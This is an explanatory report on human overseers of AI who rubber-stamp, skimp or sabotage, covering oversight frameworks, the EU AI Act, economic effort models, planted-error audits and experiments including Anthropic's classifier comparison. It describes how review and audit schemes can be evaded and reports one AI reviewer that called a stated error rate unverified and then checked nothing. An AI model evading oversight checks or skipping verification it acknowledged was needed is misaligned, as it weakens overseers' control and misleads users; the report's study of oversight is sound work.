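# When human overseers of AI withhold effort: rubber-stamping, minimal effort and sabotage

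## What human reviewers of AI are asked to do, and how they can quietly decline

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. Most commands are harmless, but some can delete files, leak private data or install malicious code, so many agents pause before a risky command and ask the developer to approve or reject it. That makes the developer a reviewer, a person whose job includes checking an AI system's outputs or actions and correcting or stopping the bad ones. Companies and lawmakers rely on reviewers as a safety measure, often the last one before an error does harm. But the measure only works if the developer reads the command, and a developer who is bored, resents the tool or expects to lose work to it can approve the command without reading it.

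AI companies also pay people to compare a model's answers and mark the better one, and then train the model on those ratings. Caseworkers, loan officers and recruiters check automated decisions about people, such as who gets a benefit or a job interview. Safety drivers sit at the wheel of self-driving test cars, ready to brake. A safety driver may have a second or two to act after hours in which nothing happened, while a caseworker may have minutes. A rater may never learn how a bad rating affected the model.

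*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor what the system does and produces, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harms less likely and less severe. Because oversight is deliberate, an organisation has to appoint the overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure.

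The same framework separates layers of oversight. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient works in the real-time layer. A designer who watches for declining accuracy across many patients and retrains the system works in the "systemic" layer. Caseworkers, safety drivers and developers who approve commands all work in real time. Raters are closer to the systemic layer because their judgments change the model itself.

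### Four conditions for effective review

A person can hold the post of reviewer without reducing any risk. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), a reviewer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

The reviewer needs causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button or a complaints form that nobody reads does not provide it. The reviewer also needs epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation to recognise the risk and know what would avert it. A developer who cannot read the command on the screen lacks this. The third condition is self-control, the ability to decide on any available course of action and follow through. A severely sleep-deprived reviewer lacks it, and so, in one of the paper's examples, does someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous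 vehicles in a job so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. Finally, the reviewer needs fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk while giving due weight to the interests of users and other people.

Each of the four jobs can go wrong on the last condition alone:

- A developer knows exactly what a command will delete, has a working "reject" button and is wide awake, but approves without reading in order to get to lunch.
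- A rater who could easily tell the better answer picks the left-hand one every time, because the pay is per item.
- An overseer of a university admissions system deliberately overrides the outputs that rank people of colour highly. (This example comes from Sterz and colleagues.)
- A safety driver with a clear view and good brakes decides that the car can manage and opens a magazine.

Sterz and colleagues point out that the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. They summarize this as effectiveness equals moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. So the developer on the way to lunch is fully responsible for the deleted files but useless as a safeguard, because the developer lacks fitting intentions.

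Reviewers of good character can still have unfitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must pick the best candidates and also watch a hiring system for unfairness. If the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper, the two duties conflict, and the manager may stop watching for unfairness. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, adopted the term "fitting intentions" in its TechDispatch paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It added that deadlines, cost limits and profit targets often shape what a reviewer wants. Gaube and colleagues likewise warn about productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI outputs.

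Sterz and colleagues drew up a grid of sixteen factors and marked which of the four conditions each one usually helps or hinders. Training, conscientiousness, motivation and good job design improve a reviewer's intentions, while exhaustion, automation bias and conflicting roles worsen them. Accountability can do either, since a reviewer who must file a report after every override may stop overriding. None of the five technical features in the grid, which include stop buttons and explanations of the system's output, is marked as affecting intentions. If the grid is roughly right, an organisation cannot make an unwilling reviewer willing by improving the interface. The grid is based on argument rather than experiments, however, and Sterz and colleagues say that parts of it need considerable empirical research.

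Building on this work two years later, Gaube and colleagues list willingness, along with authority and skill, as part of a reviewer's "capability" to intervene. That may be convenient for a checklist, but it blurs the difference between a reviewer who can't intervene and one who won't, and the two call for different remedies.

### Could not see, did not notice, chose not to look

A reviewer may miss an error because the screen hid the relevant facts or the case needed expertise the reviewer lacked, because the reviewer's attention lapsed, or because the reviewer chose not to look. In the terms above, these are failures of epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions, respectively. Clearer information should help a reviewer who cannot see the error, and shorter shifts or well-timed alarms may help one whose mind wanders, but these measures do little for one who has decided not to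 make the effort.

Two well-known habits make the sorting harder. In automation complacency, people check a machine less because it has usually been right, without intending to neglect the task. Automation bias has more to do with the decision itself. People use the machine's answer "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a definition Sterz and colleagues take from earlier psychological work. A complacent caseworker stops opening the applicant's file, while one with automation bias may open it, find a payslip that contradicts the computer's figure, and still accept the figure. The two habits overlap a good deal in practice, and both are most likely with systems that perform well.

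Neither habit requires ill will, and up to a point both are reasonable. If a system errs once in a thousand cases, a reviewer who attends to something else risks little on any one case. But after a long run without bad consequences, the habit can become what the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey called "learned carelessness". Sterz and colleagues accept that this could be either a problem of self-control or a case of intentions that no longer fit the job, so even in theory it is hard to separate a lapse from a choice.

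A fatal crash shows how hard it is in practice to separate overseers who are unable to do the task from those who are unwilling. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to the TechDispatch paper, investigators found that the safety driver had been watching a television show on a phone, and they also faulted Uber for a design that did too little to keep the driver's attention on the road. The European Data Protection Supervisor uses the crash as an example of inability, reasoning that people are bad at sitting idle and then suddenly responding to an emergency. It could as easily be an example of unwillingness, because starting a television show is a choice, even if long uneventful drives would wear down anyone's attention.

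### Motives and behaviours

A reviewer who quietly declines to cooperate keeps the role and appears to perform it, while deliberately withholding effort or working against its purpose. Organisational psychologists would call this counterproductive work behaviour, which covers voluntary acts that harm an employer, from slacking to sabotage. Sterz and colleagues apply the term to reviewers in badly designed jobs, and give two examples: not trying to stay informed, and overriding outputs to feel needed.

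Reviewers mostly withhold effort in three ways. Rubber-stamping is approving without examining. Minimal effort is doing just enough checking to satisfy whatever the employer measures. Sabotage is knowingly letting errors through, blocking good outputs or giving false feedback. A reviewer may drift into any of these because they feel disengaged, resentful or threatened. The entries below are invented examples, and some are surely much more common than others.

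| Motive | Rubber-stamping | Minimal effort | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengaged (bored or indifferent) | Approves every command to clear the queue | Keeps each file open for as long as the timer demands, without reading it | Enters random ratings to finish sooner |
| Resentful (feels mistreated by the employer) | Approves, on the view that errors are management's problem | Checks only the cases that a supervisor will look at again | Lets through an error that will embarrass the company |
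| Threatened (expects the system to take over the job) | Approves, seeing no point in protecting a replacement | Marks the better answer but leaves out the explanation that would help the model improve | Rejects good outputs so that the system looks unready |

The bottom right-hand entry is easy to overlook because most worries about reviewers concern people who approve too much, and a reviewer who rejects a lot looks strict. Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs contain errors. A reviewer who approves everything is right 98% of the time but has a catch rate (the share of real errors that a reviewer detects and acts on) of zero. A reviewer who reads nothing and rejects 30% of outputs at random will stop about six of the 20 errors, for a catch rate of 30%, but will also block about 294 good outputs. An organisation that never rechecks the rejected outputs will see six errors stopped and a reviewer who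 seems hard to please. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, a standard way of analysing how people pick out a signal from noise. This kind of analysis counts false alarms as well as misses because a reviewer can catch errors simply by rejecting a lot.

Reviewers can withhold effort quietly because a typical log records who approved an output, what they approved and when, so a careful approval and an empty one leave the same entry. The time spent is a poor clue, since an expert may need only three seconds and an inattentive reviewer can leave a window open for ten minutes. The approval rate, or the share of all items a reviewer lets through, is also inconclusive. If a system is right 98% of the time, a perfect reviewer approves 98% of its outputs, so a high approval rate for a coding agent is about equally consistent with a diligent developer and one who isn't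 checking. Sabotage can be hidden in the same way, since a reviewer who lets an error through on purpose can always claim to have missed it. Employers can see that something is wrong when reviewers strike or openly refuse, but not when they click to approve. This makes unwilling reviewers a harder problem for people who model threats to oversight than a stop button that fails in a test.

### What the EU AI Act requires of reviewers

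In the European Union, the AI Act makes human oversight compulsory for "high-risk" AI systems, including tools for sifting CVs and managing staff performance. Human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", according to the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026). Of the four jobs described above, checking automated decisions about people falls most clearly under these rules. Approving a coding agent's commands and rating answers for training are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

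Providers, the companies that develop the systems, carry the first set of duties. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14*, they must supply a high-risk system in such a way that the people overseeing it can do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor its operation;
- remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the article names as automation bias;
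- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, two competent people must separately confirm the identification before anyone acts on it. Some police, border and asylum uses are exempt.

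Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, have the remaining duties. The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give those people the necessary support. Deployers must also keep any automatic system logs they control for at least six months.

These provisions all concern what reviewers are able to do, and none requires them to be motivated. When Sterz and colleagues compared their four conditions with the near-final text of the Act in 2024, they found causal power, epistemic access and self-control in it but little direct equivalent of fitting intentions, because the law concerns actions rather than motives. They saw two indirect links to intentions, the duty about automation bias and the Act's large penalties, but both seem weak. A reviewer can be aware of the tendency to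 over-rely on a machine and not care, and the penalties fall on "operators", such as providers and deployers, so they reach an employee only through the employer. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) similarly argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that by concentrating on providers, lawmakers did too little about design and working context as causes of the bias. In the lawmakers' defence, an inspector can examine a training record or test an override button, but it is hard to see how anyone would inspect a reviewer's motives.

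The duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them without changing the wording of Articles 14 and 26. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I. The regulation also softened a separate duty on staff training. Companies must take measures to support the development of their staff's AI literacy, but they no longer have to ensure that it reaches a sufficient level. High-risk systems already in use when the duties begin stay exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. If such a system is intended for public authorities, however, its providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

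## Economic models of how much effort a reviewer will make

Economists model the relationship between an employer and a reviewer as a principal-agent problem. The principal (the employer) relies on the agent (the reviewer) to do work that takes effort. The agent would rather not make the effort, and the principal cannot see whether they have. A contract that demands careful checking is therefore hard to enforce, so pay has to depend on something the employer can observe, such as how many items the reviewer gets through or how many outputs turn out to be correct.

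A flat fee per item gives a purely self-interested reviewer no reason to read anything. Few people are purely self-interested, but most of the models below leave out pride, conscience and boredom. In effect, they assume that the reviewer lacks fitting intentions, and show what it would cost to get the behaviour that a willing reviewer would provide anyway.

### Why an overseer might choose not to look

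A reviewer who approves without looking may be acting in good faith. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a subordinate proposes a project to a superior, who can overrule the proposal. Both must make an effort to learn what the possible projects are worth, and either may learn nothing. Some projects would do serious damage, so a superior who has learned nothing won't risk picking one herself. But the subordinate's interests partly match hers, so on average she does better with his proposal than with no project. Her best move is therefore to rubber-stamp it, which gives him real authority even though she keeps the formal authority.

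Suppose the subordinate finds a good project 90% of the time, and his favourite is worth 80% as much to his supervisor as her own favourite. Without investigating, she can expect 72% of the best possible result, so her own investigation can add at most the other 28%. If he found a project only half the time, it could add as much as 60%. She therefore investigates less as the subordinate gets better at finding projects. She also investigates less when she has too many other decisions or too little time.

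If the subordinate is an AI system, this model describes a busy reviewer fairly well. But the superior in the model bears the loss if a bad project goes ahead. She wants to make the right decision, and rubber-stamps only when checking would take more effort than it is worth. An employee who reviews AI outputs for a company bears little of the company's loss, so has even less reason to check.

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapted the model to people who work alongside AI. The human must make an effort to find a good option, while the AI's search takes no extra effort. A human who expects the AI to find an acceptable option gains less from searching, so human effort falls as the AI improves. It falls further if the AI has the final say.

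The loss of effort can outweigh the benefit of the AI. Suppose a human would search with full effort if there were no AI, and the human's favourite option is worth 80% as much to the firm as the firm's own favourite. The firm then gets 80% of the best possible result. Now suppose the firm adds an AI that finds the firm's favourite 60% of the time, and this option is worth half as much to the human as the human's own favourite. In the simplest version of the model, human effort drops from 1 to 0.7 and the firm's expected result drops to 74%. If the AI has the final say, effort drops to 0.4 and the expected result is 73%. An AI that succeeded 90% of the time would raise the firm's expected result above 80% under either arrangement. So a firm may do better with no AI than with a mediocre one, and may have reason to hold back improvements to a mediocre AI.

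Athey and colleagues also describe an "antagonistic" AI, which a firm biases against the human's tastes so that the human works harder to avoid its choices. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* (2020) illustrates the idea with hiring. A biased manager who dislikes an unbiased system's recommendations may work hard for a purpose the firm does not share, reading every application to make a case for someone who looks like the manager.

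*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to an AI without checking. In the paper's illustrative settings, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution. Because the worker has less at stake, they can rationally check less than the institution would like, even without automation bias or mistaken beliefs about the AI.

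Huang and colleagues also found that tiny differences in checking skill can lead to very different behaviour. This makes it harder to distinguish reviewers who can't detect errors from those who won't try, because people who are bad at checking gain little from trying. Training such people might increase their effort as well as their skill. But it could also backfire, because in the model, better checking skills lead some workers to rely more on the AI, which produces worse results for the institution.

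### The contracting paradox

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school showed that motivating reviewers by paying for accurate work becomes more expensive as the AI improves, because when AI errors are rare, a reviewer who does nothing still hands in nearly perfect work. They called this the human-AI contracting paradox.

A small example shows how fast the cost rises. It uses the same simple effort costs as an example in Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. The AI is wrong with probability p. The reviewer chooses a level of effort e between 0 and 1, which is also the catch rate. Effort costs the reviewer the equivalent of e²/2 dollars per item, so full care costs 50 cents, a catch rate of 0.8 costs 32 cents, and each extra bit of care costs more than the last. The employer pays R dollars for each correct output. An output is wrong only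 if the AI errs and the reviewer misses it, which happens with probability p(1 − e). The reviewer's expected gain per item is therefore

R(1 − p(1 − e)) − e²/2.

A little more effort adds pay at the rate Rp and cost at the rate e. The reviewer stops where the two are equal, at e = Rp. To get a catch rate of 0.8, the employer must set R at 0.8/p.

| AI error probability (p) | Pay per correct output (R) | Expected pay per item, careful reviewer | Expected pay per item, idle reviewer |
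|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $8 | $7.84 | $7.20 |
| 0.01 | $80 | $79.84 | $79.20 |
| 0.001 | $800 | $799.84 | $799.20 |

In every row, the careful reviewer earns only 64 cents more than the idle one. The rest of the pay is a reward for the AI's accuracy, and the employer has to pay it in order to offer the extra 64 cents.

Yin and colleagues proved a general version of the result, on these assumptions:

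- The reviewer knows the pay rule and the AI's error probability, and chooses whatever effort gives the best balance of pay against effort.
- Extra effort gets no cheaper as the reviewer does more of it, and catches no more additional errors than earlier effort did.
- Pay depends only on which outputs turn out to be correct, perhaps with some element of chance. This covers random spot checks, bonuses for high overall accuracy and comparisons with other reviewers.
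- Pay is never negative, so a reviewer can never owe the employer money.

If pay rises linearly with the number of correct outputs and the reviewer is risk-neutral, the expected pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p. Under more complicated accuracy-based pay rules, the minimum grows more slowly (with the logarithm of 1/p if the reviewer is risk-neutral), but it still has no upper limit as p approaches zero. For a risk-neutral reviewer, a fall in p from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies the minimum by 100 under linear pay, but only by three under the more complicated rules.

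The paradox depends on the assumption that pay cannot be negative, and it disappears if the employer can impose fines. Suppose p is 0.001 and the employer pays 48 cents per item but fines the reviewer $800 for each error that gets through. The reviewer again chooses a catch rate of 0.8. One item in 5,000 leads to a fine, so fines average 16 cents per item and the reviewer keeps 32 cents, exactly the cost of the effort. But few people would accept a job in which one missed error could cancel the pay for more than 1,600 items, and fewer could pay the fine if it came in the first week.

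The proof of the general result also requires a single pay rule to work at every value of p. An employer who knows p can do better, according to a calculation that is not in the paper. Suppose p is 0.001 and the employer offers $977 for every batch of 1,000 items that turns out to contain no errors. An idle reviewer would earn the bonus about 37% of the time, and a reviewer with a catch rate of 0.8 would earn it about 82% of the time. The catch rate of 0.8 is again the reviewer's best choice, and it costs the employer 80 cents per item instead of $800. However, the employer must eventually learn the truth about all 1,000 items. The batches must also grow as the AI improves, to a million items if it errs once in a million. And a reviewer who realises halfway through a batch that an error has slipped past has no reason to check the rest. Still, the paradox seems to result from how little employers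 can observe about each item more than from a law about pay.

According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, firms that face the paradox may limit or delay their use of advanced AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. A more appealing option is an AI that is predictably weak at some tasks. If the AI errs on 1% of items overall, but all its errors fall within a recognisable tenth of the items, it errs on 10% of that tenth. The pay needed per correct output therefore drops from $80 to $8, and the reviewer can ignore the other items.

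Employers can also stop asking for careful work. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026), a discussion paper from the labour economics network IZA@LISER, models jobs in which careful work always succeeds and minimal effort sometimes does. If a worker needs $1 to make up for the extra effort of careful work, the employer must pay at least $2 per success to get careful work when minimal effort succeeds half the time, $10 when it succeeds 90% of the time and $100 when it succeeds 99% of the time. The paper's main argument is that AI makes adequate work easier by more than it makes excellent work easier. This increases the extra effort that careful work takes, and so the pay needed to get it. Firms may then turn "good jobs", with high effort and high pay, into "bad jobs" with little of either, even when the good jobs create more value in total. In some cases both the workers and the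 firm end up worse off.

If this is right, some rubber-stamping is the employer's choice. A company that needs a human to sign off on each decision may settle for a signature without careful review if careful review would be too expensive. Fahn and colleagues found that the shift is most likely where workers have poor alternatives. Reviewers who could easily get another well-paid job must be paid well anyway, so the employer can tie their pay to results at little or no extra cost.

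*Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) describes the same free-riding in investment firms. Better AI makes an investment more likely to succeed even when the worker shirks, so the firm must pay the worker more to motivate effort. In this model, AI can increase both this extra pay and the demand for workers. In all of these models, rarer errors raise the pay needed to motivate effort, but the models differ on whether employers will keep paying for it.

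### Paying for planted errors

In Yin and colleagues' solution, the employer inserts known errors (called "sentinel" tasks) into the stream of work and pays the reviewer a bonus for correcting each one, rather than for accuracy. The reviewer doesn't know which items contain planted errors, and so must check them all to collect the bonuses.

Suppose the employer plants errors in a share r of the items and pays a bonus of b dollars for each one caught. The reviewer's expected gain per item is now rbe − e²/2, which is highest at e = rb. This no longer depends on the AI's error probability p. With r = 0.05 and b = $16, the reviewer catches 80% of errors, planted or real, since the two look alike, whether the AI errs once in ten items or once in a million. The expected bonus is 0.05 × 16 × 0.8, or 64 cents per item, which is how much more the careful reviewer earned than the idle one in the table.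 The employer can now pay that difference alone, because an idle reviewer catches no planted errors and earns no bonus.

The employer can plant fewer errors by paying a larger bonus for each. A rate of 1% with an $80 bonus gives the same effort and the same expected cost, although reviewers who dislike risk would value the rarer bonus less. The 64 cents leaves out the work of making the planted errors and removing any that the reviewer misses. If a developer approves a planted command that would delete a company's files, something else must stop the command from running.

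The bonus must also be designed so that a reviewer can't earn it by rejecting everything. In Yin and colleagues' model, the reviewer must supply the right answer, so rejecting everything doesn't work. But a developer who can only approve or reject a coding agent's commands could collect every bonus by rejecting every command. The developer would earn 80 cents per item for no effort, more than an honest reviewer gets. To prevent this, an employer would have to make the bonus depend on approving good commands as well.

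Yin and colleagues tested the scheme by simulating labelling projects with real data. In one, based on a Pew Research Center survey after the 2020 US election, combining planted errors with a smarter choice of items cut the budget needed for a given precision by about 80%. In another, on the structure of proteins, the saving was about 70%. But the reviewers were also simulated, and they chose their effort by the formula. In one check, they responded to the bonus only a quarter to three-quarters as strongly as the employer expected, and the scheme still beat the alternatives. The simulations support the arithmetic, but only experiments can show whether people respond to bonuses in a similar way, or whether regular testing makes them dislike the job.

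### Resentful reviewers and saboteurs

In these models, the reviewer may be lazy but never wants the system to fail. Yin and colleagues do not model a resentful or threatened reviewer who might want it to fail, so the extension below and its numbers are not theirs.

Suppose the reviewer gets satisfaction worth s dollars from each real error that gets through, and cannot tell real errors from planted ones. Real errors occur in a share (1 − r)p of the items, and the reviewer misses a share 1 − e of them. The expected gain per item becomes

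rbe + (1 − r)sp(1 − e) − e²/2,

and the best choice is e = rb − (1 − r)sp, or zero if that is negative. With the same bonus as before, s = $20 and p = 0.01, effort falls from 0.8 to 0.61.

This reviewer still works fairly hard, even though missing a real error brings $20 of satisfaction and catching a planted one brings only $16, because there are about five planted errors for every real one. Any error the reviewer finds is therefore probably worth money. The employer can restore the old catch rate by raising the bonus to $19.80. If the AI errs on one item in a thousand, the same grudge lowers effort only to 0.78, but if it errs on one in ten, the reviewer stops checking. Resentment therefore does the most damage when the AI is poor, which is the reverse of the contracting paradox.

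The same formula applies to a conscientious reviewer, for whom s is negative because missing an error bothers them. With no bonus or planted errors, a reviewer who minds each missed error as much as losing $20 would choose a catch rate of 0.2 when p is 0.01 and 0.02 when p is 0.001. So even a reviewer with good intentions may check very little, if what they care about is the number of errors likely to get through. People who check out of habit or professional pride may not reason this way.

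The scheme fails if reviewers can recognise planted errors before doing any checking, perhaps because the errors are cruder than the AI's own mistakes. A saboteur, or a reviewer who is merely lazy, can then examine those items carefully and approve everything else. The employer sees a 100% catch rate on planted errors even though the reviewer catches no real ones.

Yin and colleagues discuss this danger and suggest reusing the AI's real past mistakes, which look like any other AI error. Partial recognition does less harm. If a reviewer looks at an ordinary item and estimates a 4% chance that it contains a planted error, when the true rate is 5%, effort on that item falls from 0.8 to 0.64. Yin and colleagues also argue that planted errors can be somewhat easy to correct, provided that finding them takes as much checking as finding real ones, since someone who has read a whole document and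 found a mistake might as well fix it.

That last argument holds for a lazy reviewer but not for a saboteur. A saboteur who can tell planted errors from real ones only after finding them will still do the checking to earn the bonuses, but will then correct only the planted errors. The employer sees a reviewer who catches 80% of planted errors and spends a proper amount of time on each item. A bigger bonus would make the saboteur read more carefully but wouldn't stop any more real errors. The employer would need to audit some of the real outputs to discover the problem.

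### Whether lost effort matters when errors are rare

Whether an AI that hardly ever errs still needs checking depends on how much harm a single error would do. If the harm would be small, perhaps nobody needs to check it, and there is no paradox to solve.

If each error that gets through costs the employer L dollars, an idle reviewer costs the employer an average of pL per item. When p is 0.001 and L is $80, that is 8 cents, so paying a reviewer $800 per item would cost far more than it saves, and so would the planted-error scheme at 64 cents. But if the error wipes out a customer database and costs $100,000, idle review costs $100 per item. Leaving aside the cost of making the planted errors, the bonus scheme pays for itself when an error costs more than about $84 at p = 0.01, or more than about $840 at p = 0.001. Low error rates therefore make lost effort harmless when mistakes are cheap,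 but not when a mistake costs many thousands of times as much as a check.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) works out a similar threshold in minutes of work. Suppose it takes five minutes on average to find an error in a draft that has one, ten minutes to repair it, and ten hours to deal with it if it gets through. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of the AI's drafts contain an error. The threshold falls to about 0.08% if an error that gets through takes 100 hours to deal with, and rises to 10% if it takes one hour.

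A reviewer who bears only one of the ten hours will use the wrong threshold. When the AI errs on 5% of drafts, the reviewer will see no point in the checks the employer wants. Company liability, like the AI Act's penalties, affects this reviewer only indirectly. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) similarly concludes that making the operators of AI systems liable can be desirable only if it leads to monitoring.

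Above the threshold, a willing reviewer in Lijo's model spends less time checking as the AI improves, and the share of finished drafts that contain an error stays the same. In the ten-hour example, that share is about 0.85% whether the AI gets 2% or 20% of its drafts wrong. So some of the decline in checking that looks like complacency may be sensible, and an employer who sees reviewers speed up after an upgrade cannot conclude that they have stopped caring.

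The employer also has to know the error rate before deciding that nobody needs to check the drafts. Lijo calculates that it takes 352 checked drafts with no errors to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%. A threshold ten times lower requires about ten times as many drafts. If bored reviewers did that checking, a clean record could mean that they missed errors.

Lijo also tested how checking effort responds to the stated error rate, using AI models rather than people as reviewers. One model drafted short financial briefs with nine figures each, and another, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reviewed them. The reviewer could look up the true figures one line at a time. It was told that each lookup took three minutes and each missed error would lose ten hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of the drafts contained an error.

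When the reviewer knew the true error rate, it mostly chose the option with the lower expected cost. At a 2% error rate, it checked nothing in about three-quarters of reviews. At 5%, where checking everything and checking nothing cost nearly the same, it checked every line in 54% of reviews. From 10% upwards, it always checked every line. It almost never checked just a few lines, although Lijo's model predicts that checking increases gradually with the error rate.

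Lijo then told the reviewer that 3% of the drafts contained an error when the true figure was 30%. The reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per brief, out of a possible nine, and wrong figures survived in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it had the correct rate. This was entirely due to reduced effort, because the reviewer corrected every wrong figure that its lookups exposed. Telling it to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified did not help much. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

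The test separates effort from ability more cleanly than most studies of people could, because the software counted every lookup and Lijo knew every error. But it involved only one model, whose instructions stated the costs of checking. The model had no wage, no boredom and no job to lose, so its behaviour is weak evidence about what a tired or resentful person would do.

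## Laboratory experiments on attention, pay and accountability

An experiment can help separate reviewers who can't find errors from reviewers who won't look for them. The experimenter knows where the errors are, offers some reviewers an incentive, such as a bonus, and compares catch rates. If the bonus raises the catch rate, the reviewers without it were probably holding back effort. If reviewers with the bonus work longer but catch no more errors, they probably lack the necessary knowledge or skill.

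A bonus that changes neither effort nor catch rate is harder to interpret. It may have been too small or too hard to win, or the reviewers may already have been doing their best. Participants also choose these tasks and usually leave after an hour or two, so they have little reason to resent an employer or fear being replaced. The experiments are therefore mostly about disengaged reviewers.

### Reliable machines and rare targets

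Much of the early work used simulated cockpits. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people do some flight tasks by hand while an automatic system watched for faults, which it sometimes missed. After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had a constant level of reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than people whose automation alternated between more and less reliable. But when monitoring was the only task, people noticed failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. They could see the failures but missed them when other work competed for their attention, which looks more like a reasonable division of effort than inability or ill will.

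According to the research review in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, experts as well as novices become complacent. In one experiment it describes, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the whole job by hand.

People miss rare targets even when they have no machine to rely on. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Wolfe and colleagues concluded in a 2007 paper that people could still tell tools from clutter equally well, but had become more willing to answer "nothing there". Several attempts to change this failed, but it worked to interrupt the search with short practice periods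 in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. Employers who plant errors may similarly keep reviewers in the habit of finding something, apart from the effect of any bonus.

Some lapses have little to do with motivation. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review of research on automated control, reports that people cannot sustain efficient attention for hours. In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, 16 volunteers from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA supervised automation of varying reliability, and their minds wandered regardless of how reliable it was. If they had let their minds wander because they had decided to trust the automation, their minds should have wandered more when it was more reliable. However, 16 people are too few to rule out a modest effect.

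In a classic experiment, reported in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from over-relying on the aid. Accountability for other aspects of the task did not have this benefit. All the students had the same screen and much the same ability, so some of the errors must have come from a lack of effort. The experiment also suggests that making reviewers answer mainly for speed will not make them more careful.

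### One dangerous command among many safe ones

In a 2026 experiment, Anthropic compared 1,053 human testers with an automated classifier that checks its coding agent's actions and blocks risky ones. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presented the comparison as part of the case for using the classifier instead of asking most users to approve each action.

A research company recruited the testers, whom Anthropic describes as paid professionals, for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the company recorded whether the tester approved it.

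Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to reconstruct the full comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding a tester behind the classifier would have stopped only six more commands, 943 instead of 937. The testers blocked about 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed. Perhaps the missed commands also looked more harmless to people.

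Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code users reject about 3% of permission prompts in ordinary use, so the later figure is little better than blocking at random. The decline would fit with people tiring, or with their learning from a run of harmless prompts that reading is a waste of time. But Anthropic does not say that it assigned testers at random to see the command early or late. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Tiredness can't be the main explanation for the low catch rate, because about five testers in six approved the command even early on.

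If the danger was clear and the testers were competent, many of them probably could have caught the command and didn't bother. But Anthropic reports no test of what they could do at their best, such as showing them the same commands afterwards and asking which were dangerous. Someone who tests software for a living may not be able to read every command that a coding agent runs, and would then have approved some of them even after careful reading.

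The testers also had nothing to lose, because the code was not theirs. A developer whose own files are at risk might read more carefully. But people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, so the testers may have been more careful than a developer working alone. It is unclear which effect is larger.

The study measured a low catch rate under only one set of conditions, so it cannot show how much a stronger motive would have raised it. Anthropic could have tested this without more people by offering half the testers a large reward for stopping anything dangerous. Two groups of about 526 would have given it roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting an increase in the catch rate from 13.6% to 20%.

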